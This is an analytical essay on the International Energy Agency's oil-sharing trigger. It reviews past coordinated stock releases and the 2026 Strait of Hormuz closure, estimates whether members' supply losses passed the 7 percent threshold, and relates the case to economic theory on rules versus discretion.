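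On 22 February 1995 the Board agreed that CERM would apply to disruptions of any size. Even if a loss reached the threshold for a finding, the Board would "normally" first consider giving stock releases and demand restraint enough time to be fully effective. The Secretariat was also to count planned releases when reporting whether the threshold had been reached. Suppose members using 40 mb/d lost 3.2 mb/d, or 8 percent, but planned to release 1 mb/d. The remaining gap would be 5.5 percent, and the Secretariat might have no finding to make.

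The Board did not change the treaty. The Executive Director described the decision as a new policy that imposed no new legal obligations, so a finding would still have the same legal effect. But governments had now told the officials who would make that finding that they wanted to try releasing stocks first. The fail-safe therefore remains mainly for a case in which members have already released stocks and are still more than 7 percent short.

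### Five releases before 2026

Members made five coordinated releases before the one in March 2026. The table gives the losses, the dates and the IEA's stated reasons.

| Release | Supply loss | Start of disruption | Decision | Volume | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, Gulf War | 4.3 mb/d (gross) | 2 August 1990 | Plan adopted 11 January, activated 17 January 1991 | 2.5 mb/d, including 2 mb/d from stocks | A possible temporary shortfall once fighting began |
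| 2005, Hurricane Katrina | About 1.5 mb/d of crude oil | 29 August 2005 | 2 September 2005 | 60 million barrels | Damage to rigs, pipelines and refineries |
| 2011, Libya | 132 million barrels by June | February 2011 | 23 June 2011 | 60 million barrels | Prolonged loss of Libyan oil |
| 2022, first release | Little yet; members feared more | 24 February 2022 | 1 March 2022 | About 63 million barrels | Russia's invasion of Ukraine |
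| 2022, second release | Up to 3 mb/d expected | 24 February 2022 | 1 April 2022 | 120 million barrels | The continuing energy crisis |

Members can act quickly when they have discretion. They took four days to decide on a stock release after Katrina and five after the invasion of Ukraine, whereas the sharing system could take up to 24 days to begin after a finding. But they took about four months in 2011 and more than five months in 1990-91. The size of the supply loss doesn't explain the difference, because members waited longest after the largest loss.

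Nor does it explain which disruptions led to a release. An IEA fact sheet from 2005 puts the gross peak loss at 2.6 mb/d during the Venezuelan strike of 2002-03 and 2.3 mb/d during the war in Iraq that followed. Members released no stocks jointly in either case, though both losses were larger than the loss of crude oil after Katrina. According to the fact sheet, the agency was ready to reinforce producers' efforts "and the markets knew it". That readiness may have helped, but its effect is difficult to measure. Katrina also damaged refineries, so the figure for crude oil understates how much fuel was missing.

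### The Gulf crisis of 1990-91

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later the United Nations Security Council banned imports from both countries. About two-thirds of the 4.3 mb/d lost had gone to IEA members, according to the IEA's history. The Los Angeles Times' *Oil Demand Off in '90; Supply Plan Established* (1991) gives the West's consumption as 38.1 mb/d. These figures imply that members had lost about 7.5 percent of their normal supplies before other producers made up any of it. MEES's *US Reluctant to Release Strategic Stocks to Dampen Oil Supply Crisis* (1990) reported that more than 7 percent of supplies outside the centrally planned economies had been cut off.

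However, the trigger depends on the net loss, and Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and others soon raised their output. The Board met on 9 August and found enough oil to replace the lost supplies, so it saw no need for sharing or CERM. It advised companies to avoid abnormal purchases and told governments to prepare. At the end of September it asked every member to take all the decisions needed for an immediate release, but it did not release any stocks.

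Members paid an average of about $34 a barrel for imported oil in October, up from $16 in July. Shortly before the invasion, OPEC had set out to raise the price to $21, so part of the increase might have happened without the invasion.

Oil & Gas Journal's *GUESSING GAMES IN AN OIL CRISIS* (1990) reported in August that the Department of Energy saw no disruption large enough to justify using the Reserve. President George H. W. Bush then announced a test sale of 5 million barrels, a small first move that the other members did not follow. GAO notes that the United States could legally have used the Reserve alone but had said it would do so only with its IEA partners.

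#### The charge of delay

In October, the Oil & Gas Journal editorial *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* (1990) accused the agency of "dawdling". The editors considered the disruption more serious than the Arab embargo of 1973-74 and wrote that if emergency measures weren't justified then, they never would be. They thought the volume of the first sale mattered little because buyers mainly needed proof that the reserves were available.

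They also attacked the agency's test. If governments wait for a physical shortage, high prices and a recession will reduce consumption until it matches the remaining supply. No shortage then appears, so the decision to wait seems correct. In December 1991, after the crisis, the Board did conclude that its reliance on the actual or imminent loss of physical supplies "was vindicated".

Peter Huggins, a senior IEA official, said there had been no actual or imminent shortage before January, for the group or any member, that could justify emergency measures. He thought prices reflected fear of a loss in the Gulf. The critics' own figures support him on the sharing system. Oil & Gas Journal's *WHAT IEA HAS TOLD THE OIL MARKET* (February 1991) put the forced reduction in fourth-quarter demand at 1.2 mb/d. Even if members had borne all of it, they would have been only about 3 percent short.

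The other part was that the situation could get much worse. Saudi oilfields were within reach of an Iraqi attack, and other producers had little spare capacity left. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA EXPECTS PRECARIOUS NEAR TERM WORLD OIL SUPPLY/DEMAND BALANCE* (1990) reported the agency's warning that a cold winter or an accident could use up what remained. Releasing 2 mb/d from stocks between 9 August and 17 January would have taken about 320 million barrels. Member governments owned or controlled roughly 1.1 billion barrels, enough for about 30 days of consumption, so the release would have used more than a quarter of their oil before the war began.

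This is a good reason to hold back most of the oil, but a weaker reason to release none. The 1984 decision referred to a significant net loss of world supply, severe economic damage and price rises caused by panic, and critics could point to all three in October. It did not require a physical shortage in members' own countries. GAO's *International Energy Agency* (1992) said the refusal raised the question of whether an early release would have reduced the economic damage from high prices. A modest sale in September, with the rest held back for the war, would probably have been a reasonable test of that.

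#### The plan of January 1991

The Board met again on 11 January, shortly before the United Nations deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait. It adopted a plan to make 2.5 mb/d available within 15 days of activation if war broke out, and authorised the Executive Director, Helga Steeg, to activate it after consulting governments. She activated the plan on 17 January, after a long round of telephone calls, as the air campaign began.

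The plan gave each country a number, which the demand agreement of March 1979 had not done. The largest contributions were as follows:

| Thousand barrels per day | From stocks | From other measures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,125 | 0 | 1,125 |
| Japan | 350 | 0 | 350 |
| Germany | 169 | 18 | 187 |
| Italy | 74 | 56 | 130 |
| France | 59 | 67 | 126 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 0 | 120 |

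France was not yet a member but took part, as did Finland and Iceland. Spain, Sweden and Turkey offered to reduce their oil use rather than release stocks. The United States supplied 45 percent of the total and more than half of the stored oil.

For six days, members had something close to an automatic trigger, because they had agreed on the event, the volumes and the official who would act. But they had chosen these terms for a particular war that was likely to start within days, when the oil was ready, and Steeg still had to consult them. They had committed to much less than in 1974, when they agreed to share oil in any future crisis.

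The plan was also hard to reconcile with the agency's position in the autumn. When Steeg activated it, she told the press that world markets were "comfortably supplied". The IEA justified the plan by citing the shortfall that fighting might cause, but the risk of war had existed since August. The Oil & Gas Journal concluded that the reserves had become a "wartime oil stash" and that the market could not count on them "unless and until bombs fall".

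Oil prices fell by a record amount within 24 hours of the first attacks. Oil & Gas Journal's *oil markets brace for price collapse as mideast war rages* attributes this partly to the planned stock release and partly to reports that the air strikes had almost eliminated Iraq's ability to retaliate. The IEA's own group of government experts called the allies' early advantage decisive and the plan's calming effect "significant". Both pieces of news reached traders at almost the same moment, so it is impossible to tell from the price how much the plan contributed.

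Buyers took only about half of the oil that the United States and Germany offered. Huggins argued that the amount available mattered more than the amount delivered, because it reassured the market. That is plausible for an insurance measure. The low uptake is also consistent with the editors' view that the market no longer needed the oil by January. The Board ended the plan on 6 March, less than a week after the fighting stopped.

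### Supply security or price management in 2011

In 2011 members released oil after a much smaller loss. By June, Libya had failed to deliver 132 million barrels, roughly 1 mb/d, or little more than 1 percent of world demand. Oil prices had risen by just over 20 percent in six months, whereas in 1990 they had doubled in two months.

According to Clayton, American officials began pressing for a release in March and at first met "nothing but resistance". President Obama called the rulers of Saudi Arabia and Kuwait in May and later pressed other leaders at a G8 summit. OPEC met in June but did not agree to produce more. On 23 June the IEA announced that twelve members would make about 60 million barrels available. The decision was unanimous, but a French official told Reuters that Germany and Italy had not been much in favour of it. News that the two countries were unlikely to support a second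 release may have added to price swings that July.

Critics said the agency was now trying to manage prices. Governments in the United States and Europe feared that expensive oil would end a weak economic recovery, and they had little political room for more public spending. Some analysts called the release an economic stimulus and suspected that Libya was only "good cover" for it. Guy Caruso of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said most refiners he had spoken to seemed to have enough oil. Companies had already spent months rearranging their supplies by the time members acted.

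The IEA answered that judging the release by specific price levels was "blinkered". Libya had produced light, low-sulphur crude, which many refineries in southern Europe needed and Saudi Arabia could not match. European companies' crude stocks had fallen well below normal by March. Stocks could fall to the bottom of their seasonal range unless other OPEC members produced more, and the release was meant to add supply until they did.

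This is good evidence that the shortage was real. But when the agency explained why the shortage mattered, it warned of a "renewed, damaging and sustained surge in international prices". Its deputy executive director, Richard Jones, later told the US Senate that the release had helped to avoid a damaging price spike. In practice, protecting supply is hard to separate from influencing the price, because a release reduces a shortage largely by lowering the price that buyers would otherwise pay. The release was legitimate under the 1984 decision because there was a real loss of supply, but its timing, after months of high prices and American lobbying, suggests that concern about the economy was a major reason for it.

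The price of Brent crude, a global oil benchmark, fell 6 percent on the day of the announcement. By the first week of July it was $4 higher than on that day, as the economic outlook had improved. Clayton still thinks the release eased the shortage. The premium for low-sulphur crude largely disappeared in the second half of the year, though returning Libyan production probably contributed.

He is more critical of how members divided the task. The United States sold crude from its own reserve, and all of it reached the market. Many European governments instead lowered the amount of oil companies had to store. Refiners there already held more than the minimum and were earning little on fuel, so they had no reason to sell more. The IEA replied that the method was "no less effective", because companies could use the extra oil when it suited them. If the rule lets each government choose its method,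 a member could therefore report millions of barrels as its contribution without adding much to supply.

In 2022 members acted on a feared loss even faster than they had on the measured loss in 2011. They agreed on the first release five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, when most Russian oil was still flowing. In 1990 they had waited more than five months after an actual loss of 4.3 mb/d. The agency's test, an actual or imminent loss of physical supplies, allows both decisions, so it does little to help oil buyers or governments predict when the next release will come.

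## The 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz

Until 2026, the simplest explanation for why the general trigger went unused was that IEA members as a group had never lost 7 percent of their oil. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz is the hardest test of that explanation, because world oil supply fell by about 12 percent in two months.

The strait is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. According to the IEA (2026), an average of 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through it in 2025, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran attacked merchant ships and its neighbours' oilfields, and by 11 March exports through the strait were below a tenth of their earlier level. Gulf producers had few other routes and were running out of storage, so they began shutting down wells.

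### The release of 400 million barrels

On 19 February, shortly before the war, the IEA's ministers ended a meeting in Paris without a joint communiqué for the first time in nine years, after the United States and large European governments disagreed about climate policy. Mint's *IEA Meeting Ends Without Unity as US Pushes to Scrap Net Zero* also reports that Washington was reconsidering its membership. Fatih Birol, the Executive Director, said that a "substantial" surplus in the oil market could soften any geopolitical shock.

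On 10 March Birol convened an extraordinary meeting of governments, and the next day all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, more than twice the combined volume of the two releases in 2022. Much of the bargaining had happened in the G7, whose energy ministers met at the agency's headquarters on 10 March. The Indian Express' *IEA agrees to release 400 million barrels of emergency oil* (2026) quotes French president Emmanuel Macron as saying that the G7 had prepared the decision and would supply 70 percent of the oil. The United States pledged 172 million barrels, Japan 80 million, South Korea 22.5 million and Germany 19.5 million, according to Enerdata's *IEA member countries agree to release 400 mbl from oil stocks* (2026).

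The decision came 11 days after the war began, slower than after Hurricane Katrina or the invasion of Ukraine but far faster than in 1990-91. Asian and Pacific members made oil available at once, and the others were to follow from the end of March. If the Secretariat had made a finding on 11 March, members would have had until 3 April to put the sharing measures into effect, so choosing a stock release instead caused little or no delay.

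The release was large by past standards but small compared with the loss. An analyst quoted in ARY News' *IEA to launch largest-ever release of oil reserves* (2026) called it "meagre", since members use about 45 mb/d and would get through 400 million barrels in nine days. It is more useful to compare the daily rates of release and loss. Members had released about 325 million barrels by 7 October, according to The National's *IEA members support faster release of reserve oil stocks* (2026). Over roughly 205 days, that is 1.6 mb/d, or an eighth of the 12.8 mb/d that the world was missing in April.

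### The 100 million barrels of October

By autumn, diesel prices had reached record highs in many countries. President Trump threatened to stop American diesel exports to Europe unless European governments did more to bring prices down. On 2 October the G7 agreed to release up to 100 million barrels of crude oil and diesel through the IEA over four months.

This was a plan to speed up the March release, though headlines made it sound like a second intervention. In the IEA's statement of 7 October, quoted in Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026), Birol said members supported "accelerating the oil stock releases announced in the Collective Action of March 2026". About 100 million barrels of the March pledges had yet to reach the market. Germany's economy ministry said it would take part in releasing the volume set in March, and JPMorgan analysts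 read the G7 announcement the same way.

Some of the oil may still be additional. On 11 October Birol wrote to all members, including those that had met their pledges, to ask whether they could release more diesel, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten*. The Governing Board met on 15 October, and the next day *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On* (Schuler, 2026) reported an agreement to speed up the release of about 100 million barrels, more than 20 million of them diesel.

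According to Al Bayan's summary of the agency's November report, members had released 349 million barrels and planned to release another 71 million by the end of February 2027, about 420 million in total. In March they had pledged 412 million barrels, according to an IEA (2026) update, of which 24 million came under a heading other than stocks. An estimated 8 to 32 million barrels were therefore new, depending on whether those 24 million count towards the March pledge. Members had already promised at least two-thirds of the "100 million barrels".

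The oil also wasn't going to arrive very quickly. The 71 million barrels were about twice what members had withdrawn in September and October, but they were to be spread over almost twice as long, so the average rate stayed near 0.6 mb/d, although withdrawals may already have been faster in October than in September.

### How much oil the members lost

The IEA publishes monthly figures on supply, consumption and stocks, but it does not appear to have published a calculation of its members' loss for the trigger. The estimates below are rough combinations of its general figures, not the agency's own estimates.

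The quickest way to estimate the members' loss of supply is the fallback method in the 1994 emergency manual, which assumes that members lose the same percentage as the world. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for May puts world supply in April at 95.1 mb/d, 12.8 mb/d less than in February. The affected Gulf countries were producing 14.4 mb/d less, but other producers had made up part of the loss. The net fall, from 107.9 mb/d, is 11.9 percent. The same calculation gives 10.2 percent for March and, with figures from the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for June, 12.6 percent for May. By this method, the members passed the 7 percent threshold in the first month of the war and the 12 percent threshold in the third.

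It is unclear whether the Secretariat would still use the method. The IEA's current public description of its emergency procedure mentions neither the manual nor the 7 percent threshold.

February is also a high baseline, because producers were then pumping more oil than the world used. Supply in April was 8.9 percent below average world consumption in 2025, which was 104.4 mb/d.

A second method estimates the members' shortfall directly from OECD figures, which are a reasonable substitute because all the members belong to the OECD and only a few other countries do. The OECD used 45.9 mb/d of oil in 2025. In April 2026 it used about 1 mb/d less than a year earlier, or roughly 44.9 mb/d, but 4.9 mb/d of that came from onshore storage. Its own production and net imports therefore supplied only about 40 mb/d, a shortfall of 5.9 mb/d from the 2025 level.

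Two adjustments could reduce this figure. First, the amount of oil at sea worldwide rose by 53 million barrels in April, or 1.8 mb/d, and some of it was in transit between members. An American cargo bound for Japan, for example, had left American storage but had not yet arrived. Second, under the Board's 1995 decision, planned emergency releases count towards closing the gap. The table assumes that releases in April ran at the average rate of 1.6 mb/d.

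| Estimate for April 2026 | Shortfall | Share of normal supplies |
|---|---|---|
| World supply compared with February | 12.8 mb/d | 11.9% |
| World supply compared with 2025 consumption | 9.3 mb/d | 8.9% |
| OECD production and net imports | 5.9 mb/d | 12.9% |
| The same, minus emergency releases | 4.3 mb/d | 9.4% |
| The same, minus the extra oil at sea | 4.1 mb/d | 8.9% |
| The same, minus both | 2.5 mb/d | 5.4% |

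Only the last estimate is below 7 percent, and it holds only if every extra barrel at sea was heading for a member. That is unlikely, because much of the additional crude from the Atlantic was going to Asia, where most of the large buyers are not members. American exports to non-members explain little of the loss, because about 1.1 mb/d of the 1.3 mb/d increase in US crude exports in April went to other OECD countries.

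The treaty measures a shortfall against consumption before the crisis. The IEA estimated that world supply was about 6 mb/d, or less than 6 percent, short of demand from March to June, but high prices and missing deliveries had already reduced that demand. The estimate therefore does not show that the shortfall stayed below the treaty's threshold.

The members as a group therefore probably lost more than 7 percent in April. This estimate uses preliminary data for one month, and the data were changing fast. In May the agency expected world consumption in the second quarter to be 2.45 mb/d lower than a year earlier, and in June it put the fall in deliveries at 5 mb/d. If OECD consumption in April was also lower than first reported, the members received even less oil than the table shows.

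### Japan and South Korea

Asia had received about 80 percent of the oil that passed through the strait, and Japan and South Korea were the most exposed of the large members. The May report estimates their crude imports from tanker data. The table compares the fall in those imports with consumption in March 2025, used as the normal level because the report gives no annual average for either country.

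| mb/d | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Crude imports, February 2026 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Crude imports, April 2026 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Fall | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Normal consumption | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Fall as a share of consumption | 59% | 40% |
| Loss that would reach 7 percent | 0.22 | 0.18 |

These percentages overstate the loss if February's imports were unusually high or if cargoes due in April arrived in early May. Refiners with full tanks may also have chosen to buy less because prices were very high. South Korea exports refined fuel, so it could cover part of its loss by exporting less. But the table leaves out imports of refined products, which the closure also reduced.

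Japan's loss would exceed 7 percent even if seven-eighths of the fall in its imports had nothing to do with the war. South Korea's would exceed 7 percent unless other oil or lower exports offset more than four-fifths of the fall in its imports. So at least one member almost certainly qualified under the selective trigger, even if the group's loss was below the general trigger.

The selective trigger would have placed a far greater burden on other members in 2026 than in Sweden's case. After Japan and South Korea had absorbed their own share of the loss, the other members would have had to supply about 2.5 mb/d, or 6 percent of their own normal consumption. Helping two large importers would have been almost as demanding as sharing across the whole group.

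### No public record of a finding

Neither the IEA's March 2026 announcements nor press accounts of its October decisions mention a finding or a request from a member to start the sharing system. No official or government lawyer seems to have publicly explained why members left the system unused. The agency's description of its procedure cites the 1974 treaty for the reserve requirement and a duty to be ready to respond collectively, but the only response it describes is discretionary.

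This doesn't prove that the Secretariat made no finding. A finding that took effect could hardly have stayed secret, because every member would have had to carry out demand restraint and allocation. But the Governing Board meets in private, so it could have secretly overturned a finding, and the Secretariat could also have secretly turned down a request. Newspapers reported Sweden's 1979 request as soon as Sweden made it, which makes a secret Japanese request less likely.

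If the Secretariat did consider a finding, it had several possible reasons to wait. Doug Burgum, the American interior secretary, said in March, "What we have here is not a shortage of energy in the world." He called it a temporary transit problem. A transit problem would not rule out a finding under the agency's own rules, since Ulf Lantzke's letter of 1980 expressly covers interruptions of transport by war. But the letter excludes shortages that will end before sharing could do much good, so the claim that the problem was temporary is a better reason for waiting.

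That exclusion was plausible in March, when an official could reasonably have expected a short disruption, but not eight months later. The IEA's May forecast still assumed that the strait would stay shut until early June and that trade would need another two or three months to return to normal. In August only 7.6 mb/d was passing through, 13.1 mb/d less than before the war, according to Shafaq News' *IEA* (2026). By November the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of supply and the crisis was unresolved. Anews' *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026) reports that Birol saw no "credible pathway for the energy world to return to the way it was before".

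The Board's 1995 preference was to try stock releases and demand restraint first, which gave the Secretariat a more lasting reason to wait. That preference had no time limit, and the stock release that began in March 2026 was to continue until February 2027.

### What sharing would have changed

The treaty would have required members to cut consumption by 10 percent, or about 4.6 mb/d, if the loss was 12.9 percent. If the loss was 8.9 percent, the required cut would have been 7 percent, or 3.2 mb/d. OECD consumption actually fell by about 1 mb/d in April, or roughly 2 percent.

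The burden was also very uneven. Consumption fell by 9.1 percent in the OECD's Asian and Pacific countries and by 4.1 percent in Europe. These figures and the total imply that consumption rose slightly in the Americas. The original bargain called for equal sacrifice, but in April 2026 a country's sacrifice depended mostly on its distance from the Gulf.

Many governments were also encouraging people to keep buying fuel. Twenty European governments had cut energy taxes by May. Japan subsidised fuel so heavily that drivers paid less than they had a year earlier, and its deliveries of petrol and diesel hardly changed in March. Under the sharing system, these governments would have had to reduce oil use or draw instead on reserves above their required level. Because members started with large stocks, some could have met much of the obligation without rationing.

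Allocation would have made the biggest difference to Japan. After a 10 percent cut, its permitted consumption would have been about 2.9 mb/d. If it held 15 percent of the group's reserve commitments (an invented share), it would have had to draw 0.2 mb/d from its reserves, leaving it a supply right of 2.7 mb/d. With 0.7 mb/d of crude arriving, it could have claimed up to 2 mb/d from other members, less whatever refined products it was still importing.

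The market did some of this by itself. Between March and April, American crude exports to the OECD's Asian and Pacific members rose by about 0.9 mb/d, and shipments to Japan reached almost 0.6 mb/d. Companies sent the oil because buyers would pay for it, and Japan would have had to pay commercial prices under the sharing system too. This weakens the case for allocation between rich countries but does not eliminate it, because shipments to Japan were still well below its possible claim and nothing obliged the United States to let them continue.

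That risk became concrete in October, when Washington threatened to stop diesel exports to Europe. Under the sharing system, a member that owes oil must ensure that companies deliver it, so it could not have kept that oil at home with an export ban. UA.News' *IEA accelerated oil reserve release due to tight diesel market* (2026) reports that the G7 countries also said in their agreement of 2 October that they would not restrict energy exports among themselves. This was a political promise, made only after a threat, but it had the advantage over the treaty of dealing with diesel specifically. A supply right under the treaty is for an amount of oil in general, and a country short of diesel gains little from crude that its refineries can't process.

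### Prices and fuel shortages

Brent crude cost about $71 a barrel on 19 February. In April, North Sea Dated, the benchmark for physical cargoes of similar crude, averaged $120 after reaching a high of $144. It was still around $110 in mid-May. The release did not prevent a severe price shock, but nobody can observe what the price would have been without it, and several other things also held the price down.

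The surplus that Birol had mentioned in February was real and helped. Exporters around the Atlantic shipped an extra 3.5 mb/d of crude. China, which isn't an IEA member, cut its seaborne crude imports by 3.6 mb/d between February and April, more than twice the average rate of the members' release. Part of that cut was Gulf oil that never arrived, but the IEA counts lower Asian imports among the main reasons the loss did less damage to the market than its size suggests.

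Buyers behaved much as they had in 1979. In early March petrol sales in Britain were up to 39 percent higher than a year earlier, and road fuel sales in France rose by almost 25 percent. Sales then fell, which suggests drivers had filled their tanks early. The announcement of 11 March came after much of this rush, so a faster decision might have calmed some of it.

The release helped least with the fuels in shortest supply. On the day of the decision, Birol warned of "major implications for jet fuel and diesel supplies in particular". Members planned to supply 72 percent of the oil as crude, including everything from the Americas. Crude is useful only to a refinery that can process it, and in April refineries worldwide were processing about 5 mb/d less than a year before. Some could not get the right crude, a problem American crude could help with, but others had war damage.

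Jet fuel prices nearly tripled after the Gulf's exports stopped, and airlines cut routes. European flights grew by 2.6 percent in January and February but were 2.1 percent below the previous year's level in April. Several poorer countries outside the IEA had worse shortages. Pakistan, the Philippines and Sri Lanka introduced four-day working weeks, and Indian households queued for cooking gas cylinders.

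Diesel became the main problem later in the year. By early October it cost more than $6 a gallon in the United States, compared with $3.60 a year earlier. In Europe it had reached a record €2.24 a litre, up from €1.59 before the war, according to The National. Attacks on Russian refineries and other effects of the war in Ukraine contributed to the increases. Members did not agree to give diesel priority until October, seven months after Birol's warning, though they still held more than 200 million barrels of it in emergency stocks.

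There is a case for having held some stocks back. Nobody knew how long the strait would stay closed, and attacks on Saudi energy facilities resumed in the autumn. American reserves had already fallen to about 284 million barrels, the lowest level since 1982, and were due to fall to about 243 million. GAO had also warned that the American reserve was ageing and had no target size (Occhino 2026, *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster*). But these are mainly arguments for saving crude. The members had enough diesel for a modest release in the summer, before diesel reached its record price, and it was still trading above $200 a barrel in November.

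## Why governments avoid rules they agreed to

In April 2026 the IEA's members together had probably lost more than 7 percent of their oil supply, and at least one member almost certainly had. Governments still kept to a stock release whose size and timing they chose themselves. Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1970s about when governments should bind themselves in advance and why they often avoid doing so.

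An advance commitment binds a government to take a particular action if a specified event occurs. A government that keeps its discretion promises only to do what seems best when the time comes. Most arrangements combine commitment and discretion.

### The case for committing in advance

In 1948, the economist Milton Friedman argued for rules on the grounds that officials don't know how strongly or how soon their measures will work, so they may do damage by constantly adjusting them. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a well-informed and well-meaning government can end up worse off by choosing the best policy at every step, because people act on what they expect the government to do later.

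One of their examples is a flood plain where society as a whole would be better off if nobody built. If people believed the government would never protect the area, they would live elsewhere. But they know the government will protect the houses once they are there, so they build.

Suppose homeowners value living on a flood plain at $10 million, a flood would cost them $50 million, and levees cost $30 million. Once the houses exist, the levees are worth building because they cost less than the flood. But society has spent $30 million for a benefit of $10 million. If people had believed the government would refuse to build levees, they would not have built the houses, and society would have been $20 million better off.

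Economists call this a time consistency problem, and it was central to the work for which Kydland and Prescott won the Nobel Prize (2004). In their two-period version, the government sets policy π₁ now and π₂ later, people make decisions x₁ and x₂, and S is society's welfare. A government that chooses π₂ at the time takes x₁ as given and stops where a small change brings no further gain:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

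A government that can commit itself also counts the effect of π₂ on the earlier decision:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The government in the flood plain ignores the added term. The two conditions are equivalent only if expected policy doesn't affect x₁, or if a change in x₁ doesn't affect welfare.

Kydland and Prescott suspected that oil companies were not investing in new sources because they expected price controls. Companies that expect a tax on "excessive" oil profits also invest less, which reduces future supplies, even though the tax looks harmless because it can't change past investments.

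Oil-importing governments also decide before a crisis how much oil to store and whether to arrange private deals with producers. If they doubt that others will share, they have more reason to make such deals. Alm (1981) thought the spread of government-to-government sales already raised serious questions about whether the IEA agreement would work. A government that has made political concessions to get its own contract will be reluctant to let the oil go to a neighbour.

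Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that Kydland and Prescott's problem arises even in a society of identical households. IEA members differ in how much oil they produce and whom they buy it from, so they also face the more familiar problem that insurance looks less attractive to those who turn out not to need it.

Suppose two countries are equally likely to be the target of an embargo. Shared oil is worth $10 billion to the target and costs the other country $4 billion. Before the embargo, each expects to gain $3 billion from an agreement to share. Once the exporters have chosen their target, the other country knows that sharing will cost it $4 billion, and its only gain is that the agreement survives for the next crisis.

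If a refusal would end the agreement, and the country gives each crisis a fraction d of the weight of the one before, the agreement's future is worth 3d/(1 − d) billion dollars. This exceeds $4 billion only if d is above four-sevenths, or about 57 percent. With a crisis every ten years, a treasury that discounts the future by less than about 6 percent a year would still share, but a minister who expects to leave office before the next crisis might not.

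Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks them. They also wanted the rules to be slow and difficult to change, for instance by having new rules take effect only after a two-year delay. But they made an exception for "emergency situations", and the oil-sharing system applies only in emergencies.

### The case for deciding at the time

Drafters can't foresee every crisis, and governments can do harm by following a rule that fits a crisis badly. The treaty, for instance, gives countries a claim to oil in general, which would have been an awkward remedy for the diesel shortage of 2026.

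Kydland and Prescott's model can handle uncertainty by making the promised action depend on observable events. But someone has to anticipate those events, and people have to agree on whether they have occurred. In 1979 officials and companies disagreed about how much oil was missing and why.

Following a rule can also make a crisis worse. According to Gottlieb, in *Post-Hegemonic Regimes and the Prospects for International Cooperation*, the Governing Board feared in 1979 that starting to allocate oil would cause panic and hoarding. He takes this from the political scientist Ethan Kapstein, who objected that the whole purpose of the system was to prevent a scramble for oil.

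Kapstein's objection is reasonable, but the fear had some basis. Every buyer would have learned from a finding that officials considered the shortage severe, and up to 24 days could then have passed before the measures took effect. Companies could have used that time to fill their tanks. A faster procedure would reduce this danger but leave less time to check the data.

Discretion also makes buyers uncertain. In October 1990 the Oil & Gas Journal complained that the IEA would not give "a hint of when it might" recommend using emergency reserves. Refiners who can't tell whether governments will release oil next week or next year have a reason to hoard, which is what officials had feared a rule would cause.

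### Escape clauses, graded responses and defaults

An escape clause suspends an obligation in specified circumstances. It makes a rule safer to sign, but without a limit, governments will use it whenever the obligation is inconvenient. Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), describes one such limit in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Members could discriminate between trading partners only under specific conditions, and other members were justified in retaliating against a country that went beyond those conditions.

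The exclusions in Lantzke's 1980 letter worked as an escape clause without such a limit, because nobody faced a penalty for reading them broadly.

Under a graded response, the obligation grows with the problem. The sharing system is graded only from 7 percent upwards, so a tiny difference in the estimate can decide whether members owe large cuts or none. If there were no threshold and members who together normally use 40 mb/d had to cut consumption by the same percentage as the loss, they would owe 2.76 mb/d at 6.9 percent and 2.8 mb/d at 7 percent. Few governments would argue over that difference.

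Governments would then have to act in small disruptions too. They would probably resent this and would still have some incentive to understate every loss. But they would get regular practice, and other members would find out early which governments didn't comply.

Under a default, a rule takes effect unless enough governments vote to stop it, as oil sharing does after a finding of a shortage. Governments can't block the rule by keeping quiet or failing to agree, but it still needs a starting event that a reluctant official would find hard to ignore.

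### How scholars have read the IEA

In *The international energy agency*, the American political scientist Robert Keohane (1978) described the agency's emergency system as the result of bargaining in which the United States had the most influence. A core group of the United States, Germany and the Secretariat dominated the agency's politics.

Keohane (1982), in *International agencies and the art of the possible*, argued that international organisations matter more for helping governments agree than for making and enforcing rules. In 1979-80 the IEA relied on informal negotiation instead of its formal emergency powers, which he saw as a sophisticated response to the limits on what such an organisation can do. He thought the IEA could improve cooperation "at the margin".

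Keohane's *After Hegemony* gives the theory behind this reading. Governments often fail to make deals that would benefit all of them, because negotiating takes a lot of time and effort and they don't know what the others will do. Keohane compares this to the market for used cars. Buyers can't tell which cars are defective, so they offer less for every car, and owners of good ones may refuse to sell. Dealers with a reputation to protect can make these sales possible.

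Lasting international arrangements, which he calls regimes, do something similar for governments. They provide information and a place to negotiate, and they discourage governments from breaking promises, because one breach casts doubt on other agreements. But their rules are "rarely enforced automatically", and governments change, bend or break them to suit their needs at the time.

On this reading, an agency can be useful even if its emergency powers go unused. Keohane also argued that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, which helps explain why members kept a treaty they weren't using. Horwich and Weimer noted in *The Economics of International Oil Sharing* (1988) that the oil-sharing plan was still in place fifteen years after the embargo. But Keohane saw limits to flexibility, and in the last chapter of *After Hegemony* he writes that governments may sometimes do better to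 be "tied to the mast", like Ulysses passing the Sirens.

Economists asked whether moving oil between countries would help at all. In *Responding to International Oil Crises*, Weimer and Horwich (1988) assessed the likely effects of sharing separately from members' record on cutting demand and from the agency's guidelines on stocks. This separation matters because someone can reject sharing and still support the rest of the programme. The Oil & Gas Journal did so in 1997, when it called the sharing requirements unnecessary and blamed them for eroding confidence in emergency stocks. In its view, the agency would hesitate to call for a release because members might refuse to share.

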